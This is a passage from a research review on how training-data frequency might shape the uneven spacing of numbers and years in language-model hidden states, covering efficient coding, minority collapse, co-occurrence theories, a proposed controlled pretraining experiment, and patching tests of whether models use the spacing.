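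The assumption about reward is partly right. A language model's training loss adds up its errors in predicting each token, so contexts that contain a common number carry more total weight. It is less clear how much the model gains by distinguishing 50 from 51. The distinction matters when the number has to reappear later in the text, but in many sentences the next word would be the same for either number. The loss also doesn't depend on how close a wrong number is to the correct one. When the correct next token is "50", giving probability to "51" increases the loss as much as giving it to "900". The loss therefore doesn't directly reward placing numbers on a line where neighbours are hard to tell apart and distant values are easy.

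*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* presents the derivation as an account of what would be optimal, which models follow only in part. The paper tested individual neurons in 17 models on the numbers 1 to 40. Some neurons responded steadily more or steadily less as the number rose. Others, present in every model, responded most to some intermediate number. Under the derivation, a position on the line should only rise with the number, so a neuron that peaks in the middle would be a poor code by itself. Many such neurons together could still encode an ordered line, so they don't refute the prediction about spacing.

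### Common features learned first

Efficient coding describes the best code under a limit, but common values could also end up farther apart without one. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts their weights in many small steps to reduce error. *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning* (Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) argues that networks trained this way learn common features earlier and end up more sensitive to them.

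Sensitivity here is the squared length of the change in a layer's activations for a small change in the input, so four times the sensitivity means twice the spacing in the full activation space.

Benjamin and colleagues found that a network trained to recognise objects in photographs was most sensitive to the hues that were common in them. When they trained a network on the same photographs with every hue shifted by 90 degrees, the pattern of sensitivity shifted to match. Testing whether frequency causes uneven spacing requires this kind of experiment, and here frequency spread the common values further apart. Frequency wasn't the only influence on sensitivity to line orientation, however. Networks trained on photographs rotated by 45 degrees became more sensitive to oblique lines but kept some of their extra sensitivity to horizontal and vertical ones, which the researchers traced to the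 networks' design.

To explain the effect, they analysed a network that multiplies an image by a matrix and is trained to reproduce the image. The perfect solution treats every pattern in the images equally, and the network is large enough to reach it. Training starts from weights near zero, and the network's response to each pattern grows at a rate proportional to how much that pattern varies in the data. After any finite amount of training, the network therefore reproduces the more variable patterns more fully. This mechanism doesn't depend on noise or limited capacity, so the thousands of dimensions in a language model are not an objection to it.

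Another experiment separated the effects of frequency and usefulness. Benjamin and colleagues trained a small network to sort striped images into 60 bins by orientation, with some orientations more common than others. They made the labels of common orientations less reliable, so that the data contained the same total information about every orientation. The network still became more sensitive to the common ones. Usefulness also mattered, since the network did not learn even frequent features if they carried no information about the labels.

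The mathematics strictly applies only to networks without nonlinear steps, and it assumes very small initial weights. It also predicts the wrong pattern of spacing for integers. Each response follows an S-shaped curve and levels off, so patterns that the network has finished learning end up with the same sensitivity. A large language model has seen each number from 1 to 10 very many times. If it has finished learning them, they should be about evenly spaced, with compression only among much rarer numbers. On a logarithmic line, by contrast, the gap between 1 and 2 is 6.6 times the gap between 9 and 10.

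Language models learn common words first. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, tracked the token embeddings of Pythia-12B and OLMo-7B through 339 saved stages of training. For each group of words, they compared the distances between embeddings at each stage with those in the finished model. The most frequent words reached their final arrangement soonest, while the embeddings of rarer words still partly reflected their random initial values.

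These traces of randomness may instead keep rare numbers apart, because random vectors with thousands of components are all about equally far from each other. For integers up to 1,000, the traces are probably small. On Cacioli's fitted curve, even 907 would appear about 1,800 times in his sample of 500,000 web documents, and models train on far more text.

### Rare classes merging

A language model can be seen as a classifier with one class for each token it might predict. Its last layer holds a vector for each class, and a token becomes more probable when the final hidden state points in the direction of that token's vector. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens to such vectors when some classes have many more training examples than others.

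Fang and colleagues simplified the problem by keeping only the last layer and treating the hidden states that feed into it as free variables. They limited the average squared length of the hidden states and of the layer's class vectors. When all classes are equally common, the best solution puts every pair of class vectors at the same angle, as far apart as possible. They then divided the classes into common and rare ones and increased the ratio between them. The vectors for the rare classes moved closer together and, at a finite ratio, became identical. At that ratio and above, the classifier gave all the rare classes equal probability for any given input. They call this minority collapse.

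The rare classes collapse together because the common classes make up most of the loss. The lengths of the vectors are limited, so the optimisation separates the common classes and leaves the rare ones unseparated. The formal proof covers only the limit of an infinitely large ratio, and the finite threshold comes from numerical solutions. Experiments found the same collapse in image classifiers with ten classes when researchers reduced the number of examples in three, five or seven of them.

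For numbers, rare values should merge while common ones stay apart, which is the same direction that efficient coding predicts. But the image classifiers were trained under very different conditions from language models. They were trained for 350 passes through their data, with a penalty on large weights that keeps the vectors short, while language models are usually trained on most of their text only once or a few times.

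The merging also ignores numerical order, so it would pull a rare number towards every other rare token and produce a cluster at the rare end instead of a line with shrinking gaps. It also can't act directly on whole years in models such as Llama 3 and OLMo2, which split a year into two tokens and so have no class for 1990 or 1890. The high similarity that Li and colleagues found among future years looks like such a cluster, but a lack of distinct events in those years explains it at least as well.

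### Shared contexts

The theory of Karkada and colleagues leaves frequency almost no role. It starts from how often two words appear near each other, compared with how often they would do so by chance. If Pᵢ is the frequency of word i and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which i and j appear together, the relevant quantity is

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ),

which is close to the logarithm of Pᵢⱼ/(PᵢPⱼ) when that ratio is near 1. Simple word-embedding methods learn vectors whose similarities reproduce the largest patterns in M.

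Dividing by how often two years would appear together by chance removes the effect of frequency. If 1990 and 1991 are each ten times as common as 1890 and 1891, they should appear together 100 times as often by chance alone. If they do, M is the same for both pairs.

Karkada and colleagues then assume that M depends only on the number of years between two dates, and they report that this describes text from Wikipedia well. With enough dimensions, the similarity of two vectors equals M, so the squared distance between them is

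Mᵢᵢ + Mⱼⱼ − 2Mᵢⱼ.

Under the assumption, consecutive years are always the same distance apart in the full space. Recent years are therefore neither compressed nor expanded, however common they are, although projecting the curve onto one line can still make the spacing look uneven.

The even spacing comes from the assumption, and the kinks at the two world wars show where that assumption fails. The theory already removes the effect of how often each year appears, so if the many articles about the wars cause the kinks, they must do it by changing which words appear around those years. We can't tell from a kink whether the war years are closer together or farther apart. Their contexts could be similar because they share the same war, or distinctive because each year had its own battles.

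The arrangement of dates seems to depend more on the other words that appear near them than on how often dates appear together. In a related experiment, the researchers removed the information about how often the names of months appear together. The months still formed a circle in the right order, because words such as "ski" and "beach" are tied to times of the year. If years work the same way, the gap between 1990 and 1991 depends on how much the surrounding vocabulary changes from one to the other. More text about recent years would then widen the gaps between them only if it added information that distinguishes one year from another.

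The same theory might explain the spacing of integers without frequency. If numbers tend to appear together according to their ratio, so that 10 and 20 share contexts about as much as 100 and 200 do, then the distance between two numbers would depend on their ratio, and numbers would be spaced along the curve by their logarithms. This would explain why the measured Stevens exponent is near zero and doesn't follow the corpus exponent. This is a conjecture, because Karkada and colleagues tested months, years and US states but not the spacing of integers.

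Their proofs also cover static word embeddings, not language models, whose hidden states change with context. However, representations of years formed similar curves in the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B, so the theory appears to apply at least partly to larger models too.

### What could compress common values

None of these theories makes common values crowd together simply because they are common. Other mechanisms could, but all of those below are conjectures.

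Frequency may mean something different for birth years. Suppose the training text describes 1,000 people born in 1980 and 100 born in 1880, and each person in the older group appears in ten times as much text because people still write mainly about the most famous of them. Then 1980 is the more common birth year, but each person born that year appears less often. If a model learns less distinctive hidden states for people it has read less about, the hidden states for the 1980 group would be crowded together. Learning order would then predict compression of recent years, whereas a count of birth years suggests expansion. AlQuabeh and colleagues kept only people whose birth year the model knew, which probably removed many of the least-known names and would weaken this effect.

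Texts about recent celebrities share vocabulary, which could cause the same compression even if every person had equal coverage. Frequency would then be correlated with the compression without causing it. Comparing people who have the same occupation and similar amounts of text about them would help separate the two explanations.

A third mechanism is the variety of contexts in which a value appears. A word that appears in every kind of text co-occurs with most other words about as often as chance predicts, so its values of M are close to zero and its vector is short. Two such words would lie near the origin and therefore near each other. If common years appear in more varied text, this would bring them closer together. It can't be the main influence on integers, however, because 1 and 2 are the most common integers and lie unusually far apart.

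Finally, a model might store how common a token is. Papadimitriou and Prince found that words with similar frequency ranks moved closer together during training. If one direction in the hidden state tracks the logarithm of frequency, integers would be spaced logarithmically along it whatever the corpus exponent, because the logarithm of their frequency falls in proportion to log n. For years, the gap would depend on how fast frequency changes from one year to the next, not on how high it is. Gaps would be narrow around a peak, where neighbouring years are about equally common, and wide where mentions drop off sharply, as they presumably do near the end of the period the training text covers.

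Training frequency could produce widely spaced small integers, birth years crowded near a peak, and well-separated calendar years close to the present, a combination that no other account here explains as easily. The evidence so far is against frequency being a main cause. Cacioli found that distances between the hidden states of nouns correlated only weakly with their frequency ranks (0.04 to 0.17). Papadimitriou and Prince's result concerns token embeddings, so a model may encode frequency in its embeddings but make little use of it in later layers.

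## Tests of whether frequency is the cause

Only an experiment that changes training frequencies and then measures spacing could show that frequency causes uneven spacing, and no test so far has done both. Some compare frequency with spacing in models that are already trained, and others change frequencies but measure something else.

### Comparing training corpora

In the most direct test, Awad and colleagues counted the integers from 0 to 10,000 in four documented training corpora and fitted a power law to each set of counts. They then used PCA to draw a number line for each of nine base models (models without further training to follow instructions) trained on these corpora, and calculated a scaling rate index for each. The index tended to be higher for models trained on corpora where frequency fell more slowly as integers got larger, which means these models compressed large integers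 less.

Efficient coding predicts this direction and, for groups centred on powers of ten, an index of 10^(1−a), where a is the corpus exponent. Lowering the exponent from 0.8 to 0.7 should therefore raise the index from about 1.6 to 2.0. Checking the size of the effect would be a stronger test than checking its direction alone.

Awad and colleagues found that a steeper fall in frequency lowered the index, which counts against the claim that common values are compressed. If frequency squeezed common values together, a steeper fall would squeeze the small integers more and leave the large ones relatively far apart, which would raise the index.

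They call their evidence correlational, and it comes from nine models trained on only four corpora. Models trained on the same corpus have the same integer frequencies, so the nine provide less evidence than nine models trained on different corpora would. Models that share a corpus often share a tokeniser and a design as well, which could make their number lines similar whatever the frequencies. If each corpus counts as one case, there are only 24 ways to order the four, so a perfect match between frequency and compression would occur by chance one time in 24.

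Corpora also differ in ways other than their exponents. A corpus with a flatter distribution may contain more code, mathematics or tables, and a model might learn from such text to distinguish large numbers regardless of how often they occur. The exponent may also partly reflect how many dates a corpus contains, because 90% of the integers in this range have four digits and some of those are years.

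Comparing numbers within a single model keeps differences between models from affecting the result. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022) took this approach to arithmetic, comparing three models' accuracy on numerical questions with term counts from the Pile, the corpus all three were trained on. Cacioli summarises the finding as a strong link between frequency and accuracy. A similar study of spacing would compare the gap between neighbouring numbers with those numbers' counts, but it would have to separate the effect of frequency from that of the numbers' size.

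### Counts from other text, and matched nouns

Cacioli's corpus exponent of 0.77 comes from 6,046,515 mentions of integers in OpenWebText, an open collection of web pages. OpenWebText isn't the training data of the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models he studied, whose developers have not published theirs. With an exponent of 0.77, efficient coding predicts less compression than Cacioli measured, but the prediction would match the measurement if the models' own training text had an exponent of 0.99. The use of a different corpus therefore weakens both the mismatch as evidence against efficient coding and the general resemblance as evidence for it.

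Cacioli also tested whether any set of words with a similar range of frequencies would produce the same pattern of distances. He paired each of his 26 numbers with a noun that the model considered about as probable, on average, across five prompts. The match was close (rank correlation 0.89), but only the numbers showed a clear logarithmic gradient. Distances between the nouns followed their meanings, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.66, and hardly followed differences in their frequency ranks.

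This is fairly good evidence that token frequency alone doesn't produce the logarithmic pattern. It doesn't test efficient coding, however, because nouns such as "dog" and "table" have no natural order, so there is no line along which frequency could change their spacing. The comparison with frequency ranks also doesn't test efficient coding, because it checks whether words of similar frequency lie close together, whereas efficient coding predicts that common values lie far from their neighbours. Two very common words have almost the same rank, so a table of rank differences puts them close together.

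### Year counts and verb tense

OLMo2's training text is available, so van Adrichem and colleagues could count mentions of years in samples of it. The model was trained first on a large general web corpus and then on a smaller, curated mix, and they sampled both. They also measured the year at which the model switches tense, defined as the first year for which it gives past-tense verbs less probability than present and future ones after "In [year] there".

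| | After general web text | After curated text |
|---|---|---|
| Switch year, OLMo2-1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| Switch year, OLMo2-7B | 2022 | 2024 |
| Switch year implied by counts of the exact phrase | 2020 | 2024 |
| Switch year implied by counts within sentences | 2017 | 2023 |
| Most common year in the text | 2008 | 2010 |

When the training text changed, the switch year moved by two years in both models, in the same direction as the counts. It stayed fairly stable within each stage. This is good evidence that the training text shapes what a model associates with a year.

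But it is evidence about context more than frequency, because the switch depends on the proportion of past-tense verbs that follow each year. If every sentence about 2015 appeared ten times as often, that proportion would stay the same, and presumably the switch would too. In both stages, the most common year is 13 or 14 years before the switch year, so the model's apparent present is not just the most common year.

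This separation could help in studying spacing, which van Adrichem and colleagues did not measure. If frequency widens gaps, OLMo2's widest gaps between years should fall around 2008 to 2010. If models instead expand the years around their apparent present, the widest gaps should fall between about 2021 and 2024. Li and colleagues' results are inconclusive because three of their models separated years best close to OLMo2's most common years and two nearer the present. These models' training text may also have peaked at different years.

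Van Adrichem and colleagues also fine-tuned eight copies of OLMo2-1B on example instructions and answers in which they had shifted the years by adding a constant to every four-digit number. When asked for the current year, the models answered to within a year of the target, which was the current year plus the constant. The year at which the models switched verb tense was much harder to change. It was within a year of the target for targets of 2029 and 2041, but it stayed at 2020 for a target of 1988 and was 2022 for a target of 2223.

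If spacing is as deeply established as tense, changing the year frequencies at the end of training may have little effect on it. A test of frequency would then have to change the text from the start of pretraining.

### Changing how often agents see a quantity

One experiment varied how often each quantity appeared in training, though not in a language model. In *The emergence of numerical representations in communicating artificial agents*, Mihai, Weber and Franzon (2026) trained pairs of neural networks to play a game. One network saw an image with one to five dots and sent a message, and the other used the message to pick out an image with the same number of dots. The messages were either short sequences of symbols or simple line drawings.

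In the standard version, each quantity had 700 training images. In the second, one to five dots had 100, 200, 300, 400 and 700 images respectively, and the third reversed this order. Although human languages tend to give frequent words shorter forms, Mihai and colleagues found no clear relationship between the complexity of a message and the number of training images for its quantity, even when longer messages carried a small penalty. Accuracy was lowest in the third version, where larger quantities were rarer.

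This provides little evidence about spacing, because the researchers analysed the messages, and two quantities can have equally long messages however far apart their hidden states are. The conditions were also unfavourable for a frequency effect. Three symbols and up to five positions allow 363 possible messages, far more than the networks needed for five quantities. The most common quantity was only seven times as common as the rarest, whereas the number 1 is about 200 times as common as 1,000 on Cacioli's fitted curve. Both networks also read the images through a vision model already trained on other data, and the frequencies of the quantities in that data were the same in every version of the experiment.

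### Small numbers are also common, short and early

The main difficulty in all the work on integers is that small numbers differ from large ones in several ways at once. They are more common, have fewer digits and come earlier in counting. Coming earlier in counting itself makes them more common, because a numbered list that reaches 7 has to include 1 to 6. Such lists also place each number next to its neighbours, which gives a model information about order.

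On Cacioli's fitted curve, the logarithm of an integer's frequency is an exact linear function of the logarithm of its size, so a regression that included both could not separate their effects on the distances. His controls separate size from the number of digits, but not from frequency. Cacioli also suggests that common numbers have more variable hidden states because they appear in more varied contexts. This explanation is weakened by the same problem, since the most common numbers are mostly the smallest and size could account for the variability instead.

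The effects of frequency and size can be separated only where the frequencies of numbers depart from the smooth curve, and in real text some do. The curve would make 1 the leading digit in about 26% of mentions. Benford's law, which describes the leading digits in many collections of numbers, gives 30%, and Cacioli's counts came within two percentage points of that. Some numbers must therefore be more common than expected from their size.

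Round numbers could help test whether frequency affects spacing, because people write 200 far more often than 203 although the two are nearly the same size. The steps from 200 to 201 and from 203 to 204 each add one and change only the last digit, so size, digit circles and edit distance all predict almost equal distances. Efficient coding predicts a wider gap next to 200, while the idea that common values crowd together predicts a narrower one. Neither spacing study can check this, because neither compared individual neighbours of this size. Even a clear difference might not be caused by frequency, since people use round numbers as approximations and 200 therefore appears in different sentences from 203.

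**1945 and 2000.** The years 1945 and 2000 are probably more common in text than the years around them, which separates frequency from recency. 1945 is the cleaner case, because "2000" often describes a quantity instead of a date and because all four digits change between 1999 and 2000. The first problem led van Adrichem and colleagues to rely on counts of "In [year]" rather than of all four-digit numbers. The gaps around 1945 should be wider than those around 1955 if frequency spreads values out, and narrower if it compresses them. Frequency might not be the cause of wider gaps, though, because the distinctive events that largely explain why 1945 is common could separate it from its neighbours by themselves.

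**Character counts.** Some quantities affect a model's predictions without appearing in the text as numbers. For example, to predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width, a model has to track how many characters the current line contains. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the model's hidden states for each character count. The averages formed a winding curve, and six principal components captured 95% of the variance. When they replaced the part of the hidden state that represents one count with the average for another, the model's line breaks changed.

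Ten features in the model were each active over a range of character counts, such as 35 to 55. The ranges widened as the counts increased, much as people distinguish large quantities less finely. Neither the frequency nor the spelling of written numbers can directly explain this, because the model was tracking a count that was not written in the text.

Frequency in a broader sense could still matter. A line can't reach 60 characters without passing through the lower counts, so low counts are at least as common as high ones. But frequency should decline differently across character counts than across written integers. If most of the wrapped text in training had lines of 70 to 80 characters, counts up to about 70 would be almost equally common, and efficient coding would predict nearly even spacing up to that point. If the spacing instead widened gradually from low counts onwards, size would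 explain it better than frequency.

Counting errors could also cause the wider ranges. Gurnee and colleagues found that the model builds up its count from the lengths of individual tokens, so small errors could accumulate along the line, making the counts noisier without moving them closer together. The wider ranges therefore show that resolution can fall with size when no written number is involved, but not that the spacing shrinks.

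### A line that tracks frequency instead of size

A direction that stores word frequency could produce a logarithmic number line by itself, without any representation of size.

In *FoNE*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues propose building number embeddings directly from waves, partly because they think ordinary token embeddings mainly reflect how often a number occurs. This could be consistent with the near-perfect wave probes of Kadlčík and colleagues, since frequency might account for most of the differences between embeddings while smaller differences still identify each number.

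Numbers that are unusually common or rare for their size could show whether a model's number line tracks size or frequency. If 100 were three times as common as its size suggests, it would sit at the position expected for 24 on a line that tracks frequency, but would stay between 99 and 101 on a line that tracks size.

A frequency direction could also produce the association that Awad and colleagues found. PCA picks out the directions with the most variation, and a steeper fall in frequency means more variation along a frequency direction. The first principal component might then align more closely with that direction and look more logarithmic, even if the model's representation of size were the same for every corpus. Researchers could test this conjecture by estimating the frequency direction from ordinary words, removing it from the hidden states of numbers, and checking whether the association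 remains.

Before treating the first principal component as a number line, researchers who use PCA could check whether it tracks the length of the hidden state or the frequency of the token. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes both comparisons in Pythia-1.4B.

Years could have a similar problem near the end of the training data. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested sentences such as "The party was fun in 2015" with different years. In six models, the probability of the sentence rose as the year approached the training cutoff, then dropped sharply. If the hidden states encode how expected a year is, those states could also change abruptly at the cutoff. The years there would then look widely spaced for a reason unrelated to their order in time.

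### An experiment that could decide

A decisive test would train otherwise identical models on versions of the same corpus with different year frequencies. It would need to separate the number of times a year occurs from the amount of information the text contains about it. Three versions, differing only in how they treat the years 1970 to 1979, would do this:

- The thin corpus keeps a random tenth of the sentences that mention one of these years.
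- The repeated corpus contains the same tenth, with each sentence appearing ten times.
- The full corpus contains all of the sentences once.

The repeated corpus contains ten times as many mentions of the 1970s as the thin corpus, but no new information about them. The full corpus contains about as many mentions as the repeated corpus, but in ten times as many different sentences. Researchers should use the same model design and tokeniser throughout, and train several models on each corpus from different random starting weights to see how much the spacing varies by chance.

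The main measurement would be the average distance between neighbouring years in the 1970s, divided by the same average for a decade that the researchers left unchanged, such as the 1950s. They should measure these distances in the full space, so that a change in the direction of a projection can't produce the result, and record how much the ratio varies across many contexts. The accounts make different predictions about this ratio.

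| Account | Thin to repeated: more mentions, same sentences | Repeated to full: same mentions, more varied sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Common values are compressed | Gaps in the 1970s shrink | No change |
| Efficient coding | Gaps widen | No change |
| Common values learned first | Gaps widen, but the difference may fade with training | Little change |
| A direction stores log frequency | The decade shifts together, so only the gaps at its edges change | No change |
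| Shared contexts | Little change | Gaps widen or narrow, depending on the new sentences |
| Size or spelling alone | No change | No change |

Under efficient coding, the relative gaps should widen by a factor of about two to ten in the first comparison, depending on the objective. Measuring the gaps at several points in training would show whether the effect lasts or whether the model just learns common years first.

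The account based on shared contexts predicts that repeating sentences will change the arrangement of years little, because repetition does not alter the mix of words around each year. Karkada and colleagues give another reason to expect little change by proving that an arrangement can survive large changes in the text when many other words depend on the same underlying variable, as names, technologies and events depend on time. A small effect would therefore not show that the training text is unimportant.

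A model may memorise sentences that are repeated ten times. If memorisation made each year's hidden states more distinctive, the gaps would widen for a reason other than efficient coding. Varying the number of distinct sentences and how often each is repeated, while keeping the total number of mentions the same, would help to detect this.

A model could be pretrained from the start on a fourth corpus in which every year is moved a century later. Van Adrichem and colleagues made other shifts of this kind, but during fine-tuning. The spacing pattern should also move by a century if the text determines it, but stay with the same digits if the numbers' size or spelling does.

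Birth years need a separate version of the test, because the number of people born in a year and the amount of text about each person can change independently. Researchers could add invented biographies to the corpus and vary both. They should also count how often each name appears with its birth year, because *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, 2025) reports that how often the two parts of a fact occur together, such as France and Paris, is strongly connected to whether models represent that kind of fact linearly. If adding more people born in 1980, with the same amount of text about each person, crowded the years around 1980, that would directly support the birth-year claim. If crowding appeared only when there was less text about each person, the cause would be how well the model has learned about the people, not how common their birth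 year is.

The main practical obstacle is that a small model may have no usable pattern for years to compare. Neither AlQuabeh and colleagues nor Li and colleagues found one in Llama-3.2-1B. But years do form ordered curves in Gemma 2 2B and in GPT-2 small, which is much smaller than Llama-3.2-1B. Researchers could first check that an unaltered small model has such a curve, and move to a larger one if it doesn't.

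## Whether models use the spacing

Uneven spacing, whatever its cause, can affect a model's answers only if later steps of the computation depend on it. A probe can't show this, because it can also recover information that has no effect on the output. Heinzerling and Inui point out that if every prompt produces its own hidden states, these states contain everything in the prompt, including details that don't affect the answer. For example, a probe might recover the number of letters in a question, although the answer almost never depends on it.

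Activation patching provides better evidence. A researcher changes a hidden state during a run and checks whether the answer changes. If moving a person's hidden state towards later years makes the model give a later birth year, position on the line affects the answer. This doesn't show that the spacing also affects it, because later layers can distinguish even closely spaced values if the noise is small enough.

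The studies below test either whether position matters at all or whether a model's errors follow a pattern that the spacing would predict. None of them tests the spacing directly, which would require moving two values closer together or further apart without changing their order, then checking whether this changes how often the model confuses them.

Patching can also mislead if the edits aren't comparable. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, adding a concept's direction to the hidden states at a fixed strength seemed to work better in larger Qwen3 models. That strength ranged from 12% to 27% of a hidden state's length, depending on the model, and the trend disappeared when the researchers scaled the edits to that length. A convincing edit should also have a larger effect than a random edit of the same size.

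### Choosing the larger quantity

Cacioli asked models which of two expressions, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", stood for the larger quantity. He mixed the wording so that models couldn't answer by comparing digits. In the 1,500 pairs, the larger number was 1.05 to 3 times the smaller. The table gives the share of correct answers, with chance at 50%.

| Task | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct |
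|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in mixed wording | 78.5% | 74.8% | 83.9% |
| Numbers in digits | 99.9% | 50.0% | 99.9% |
| Durations | 47.9% | 47.1% | not tested |
| Distances | 49.7% | 50.0% | not tested |

If a model compared noisy positions on a logarithmic line, its accuracy should depend on the ratio between the numbers. Llama's accuracy did rise with the ratio, from 75.2% at 1.05 to 89.2% at 3. Cacioli estimated a Weber fraction of 0.20, within the usual human range of 0.10 to 0.25, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.36. For Qwen he estimated 0.18, with an interval from 0.04 to 1.53, which is too wide to be very informative.

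However, Llama's errors don't look much like those a noisy number line would produce. With a Weber fraction of 0.20 and no other source of error, accuracy would be about 57% for numbers that differ by 5% and almost 100% when one is three times the other. Llama did much better than this on close pairs and much worse on distant ones. It may have worked out many of the expressions exactly and misread others, in which case spacing would explain only a small part of its errors.

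Mistral's accuracy followed the difference between the numbers more closely than their ratio, and its Weber fraction was 0.53. But the Stevens exponent of its number line was about 0.01, the same as for Llama and Qwen, so the measured spacing can't explain why Mistral behaved differently.

Llama and Qwen almost never made a mistake when comparing numbers written in digits, although their number lines are strongly compressed. Mistral scored 50% because it chose by position in the prompt. Cacioli concludes that its instruction training failed to connect the number line to the comparison. But he also reports that Llama and Mistral compared numbers in digits with more than 97% accuracy on the prompts he wrote for his first patching test. Mistral's 50% score therefore seems more likely to come from the wording of the question than from a missing ability.

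The spacing measurements and the main comparison task also used different expressions. Cacioli measured the spacing of numbers written in digits. He planned to test number words too but did not, so we don't know whether the hidden state for "three dozen" is close to the one for 36.

The results for durations and distances have a similar weakness. Both models performed at chance on these tasks despite logarithmic spacing in their hidden states, which Cacioli takes as evidence that the geometry alone doesn't enable a model to compare quantities. But the pairs mixed units, such as a year and 200 days, so the models had to convert the units first and may have failed at that step. His plan called for a single-unit version if the hidden states for equal quantities in different units were dissimilar. They were, but he didn't run that version.

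### Pushing a number along the line

Cacioli first ran the patching test on numbers written in digits. Both models already answered almost every question correctly, so the edits could change little, and the test failed in both. He then tried again with the mixed wording. He trained a probe to predict the logarithm of a number, shifted hidden states along the probe's direction in 200 prompts, and compared the change in the answer's probability with the change from shifting them along ten random directions.

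At layer 5 of Llama, the shift changed the probability by an average of 2.8 percentage points, about 4.1 times as much as shifts in random directions did. The effect changed steadily with the size of the shift. At layer 23, where the logarithmic geometry is clearest, the effect was only 1.2 times that of random directions. The effects in Mistral were smaller, at 1.1 percentage points in layer 13 and 0.1 in layer 22.

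The paper is inconsistent about the size of the effect at layer 23. The text gives 1.1 points, compared with 0.9 for random directions, but a table gives 0.1. The figures in the text match the reported ratio. If the text is right, edits at this layer changed answers, but the number direction was hardly more effective than random directions. If the table is right, no edit at this layer had much effect, so the test reveals little about the number direction.

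Neither version rules out that late layers use magnitude. Cacioli cautions that he tested only one direction, and that late layers could use magnitude in a form that a straight shift doesn't affect. The direction is also uncertain, because many others would fit his 26 numbers perfectly. Changing the information at the number may also come too late, because the model may already have copied it to the end of the prompt by layer 23.

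The choice of layer is the main difficulty in telling whether Llama uses logarithmic spacing. The evidence for that spacing comes mostly from the second half of the network, but the edit worked best at layer 5, where a logarithm fits less well. The hidden states that Llama uses to compare numbers may therefore not have the spacing that Cacioli measured.

### Less compressed models

Comparisons between models give more support to the idea that they use the spacing. Awad and colleagues found that, among their nine base models, those with less compressed number lines compared numbers more accurately. They judged accuracy by the probabilities the models gave to possible answers, which avoids one of the problems in Cacioli's tests. In those tests, the base version of Llama-3-8B scored 50% because it couldn't follow the instructions, although its number line was at least as clear as the instruction-trained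 version's.

Wider gaps should make large numbers easier to tell apart, so this is the expected direction if spacing matters. But models that differ in compression may also differ in size, training time, tokeniser and the amount of mathematics in their training text. Any of these could make a model better at comparing numbers, regardless of its spacing.

*Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Numerical Reasoning* links training frequency to accuracy, which suggests that frequency could also affect accuracy directly. A corpus with more large numbers gives a model more practice with them, which could make the line less compressed and comparisons more accurate, even if the line had no effect on the comparisons.

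Llama and Qwen compare numbers written in digits almost perfectly, which shows that a model can compare numbers well despite strong compression. The comparison errors that Levy and Geva found in Llama 3 8B also don't fit a noisy number line.

Comparing checkpoints from a single training run would be fairer than comparing nine separate models, because the design and tokeniser stay the same. The case that models use the spacing would be stronger if accuracy on large numbers improved when the gaps between them widened, and not just as training went on.

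### Moving a recalled year

The evidence that position affects the answer is much stronger for recalled years. In 2024, Heinzerling and Inui used 1,000 well-known people to find PLS directions for birth years in Llama 2 13B, then shifted the hidden states of 100 other people along them. They spread each shift over several tokens around the name and over five layers, centred about 30% of the way through the network. The size of the shift had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the birth year the model gave.

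The answers for Karl Popper, who was born in 1902, show that equal steps don't produce equal changes in years. A rank correlation can't show this. The table gives the results for two of the PLS directions, with the size of the shift on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Shift | Year given, first direction | Year given, fifth direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1941 | 2012 |
| 0.8 | 1941 | 2012 |
| 0.6 | 1932 | 1968 |
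| 0.4 | 1932 | 1957 |
| 0.2 | 1902 | 1929 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 |
| −0.2 | 1882 | 1882 |
| −0.4 | 1619 | 1882 |
| −0.6 | 1619 | 1882 |
| −0.8 | 1888 | 1880 |
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 |

The fifth direction gave the most orderly answers, but they still changed in jumps. The year went from 1968 to 2012 between shifts of 0.7 and 0.8, then stayed at 2012. In the first direction, the answer dropped to 1619 and later returned to 1888.

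The fifth direction is only weak evidence that recent years are compressed. Its largest forward shift crosses 110 years and its largest backward shift only 22, but the two shifts may not be equally long, because Heinzerling and Inui set the range of shifts from the people in their sample. A straight shift can also move a hidden state off the curve along which the years lie, and the result is for only one person.

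The jumps may also come from how the model produces an answer. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that tokenisation and common numerals contribute to them. The unedited model gave the population of Zittau, a German town, as 40,000. When they shifted the hidden state for Zittau, the stated population reached 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion, roughly the populations of China and the world. If a model tends to produce numbers that are common in its training data, its answers could be uneven even when its hidden states are evenly spaced.

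It is also unclear how specific the direction is to birth years. Shifting it also changed the model's answers for year of death, with a correlation of 0.68. Some of this is expected, since people born later usually die later. But the direction could also represent a person's era, or the size of numbers in general. In the smaller Llama 2 7B, shifts affected the intended property only slightly more than other properties, with average correlations of 0.65 and 0.53.

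*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) uses a newer method that follows the curve instead of a straight line. Modell fitted a curve to the hidden states of Llama 2 7B for songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. He then took 1,400 other works, 200 from each decade, and added the curve's position for a target year to the hidden state at the end of each title. He measured success by the extent to which the model completed the prompt with a year within two years of the target.

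The edits worked best at layer 8 or 14, depending on the decade of the work. Their effect dropped sharply after layer 15 and was gone by layer 20 of 32. Heinzerling and Inui also got their best results fairly early, between 20% and 40% of the way through the network. By contrast, AlQuabeh and colleagues found the compressed line for birth years at layer 29. They read it at the question mark, which comes after the name, so the model could still use it there, but nobody has tried to edit that line.

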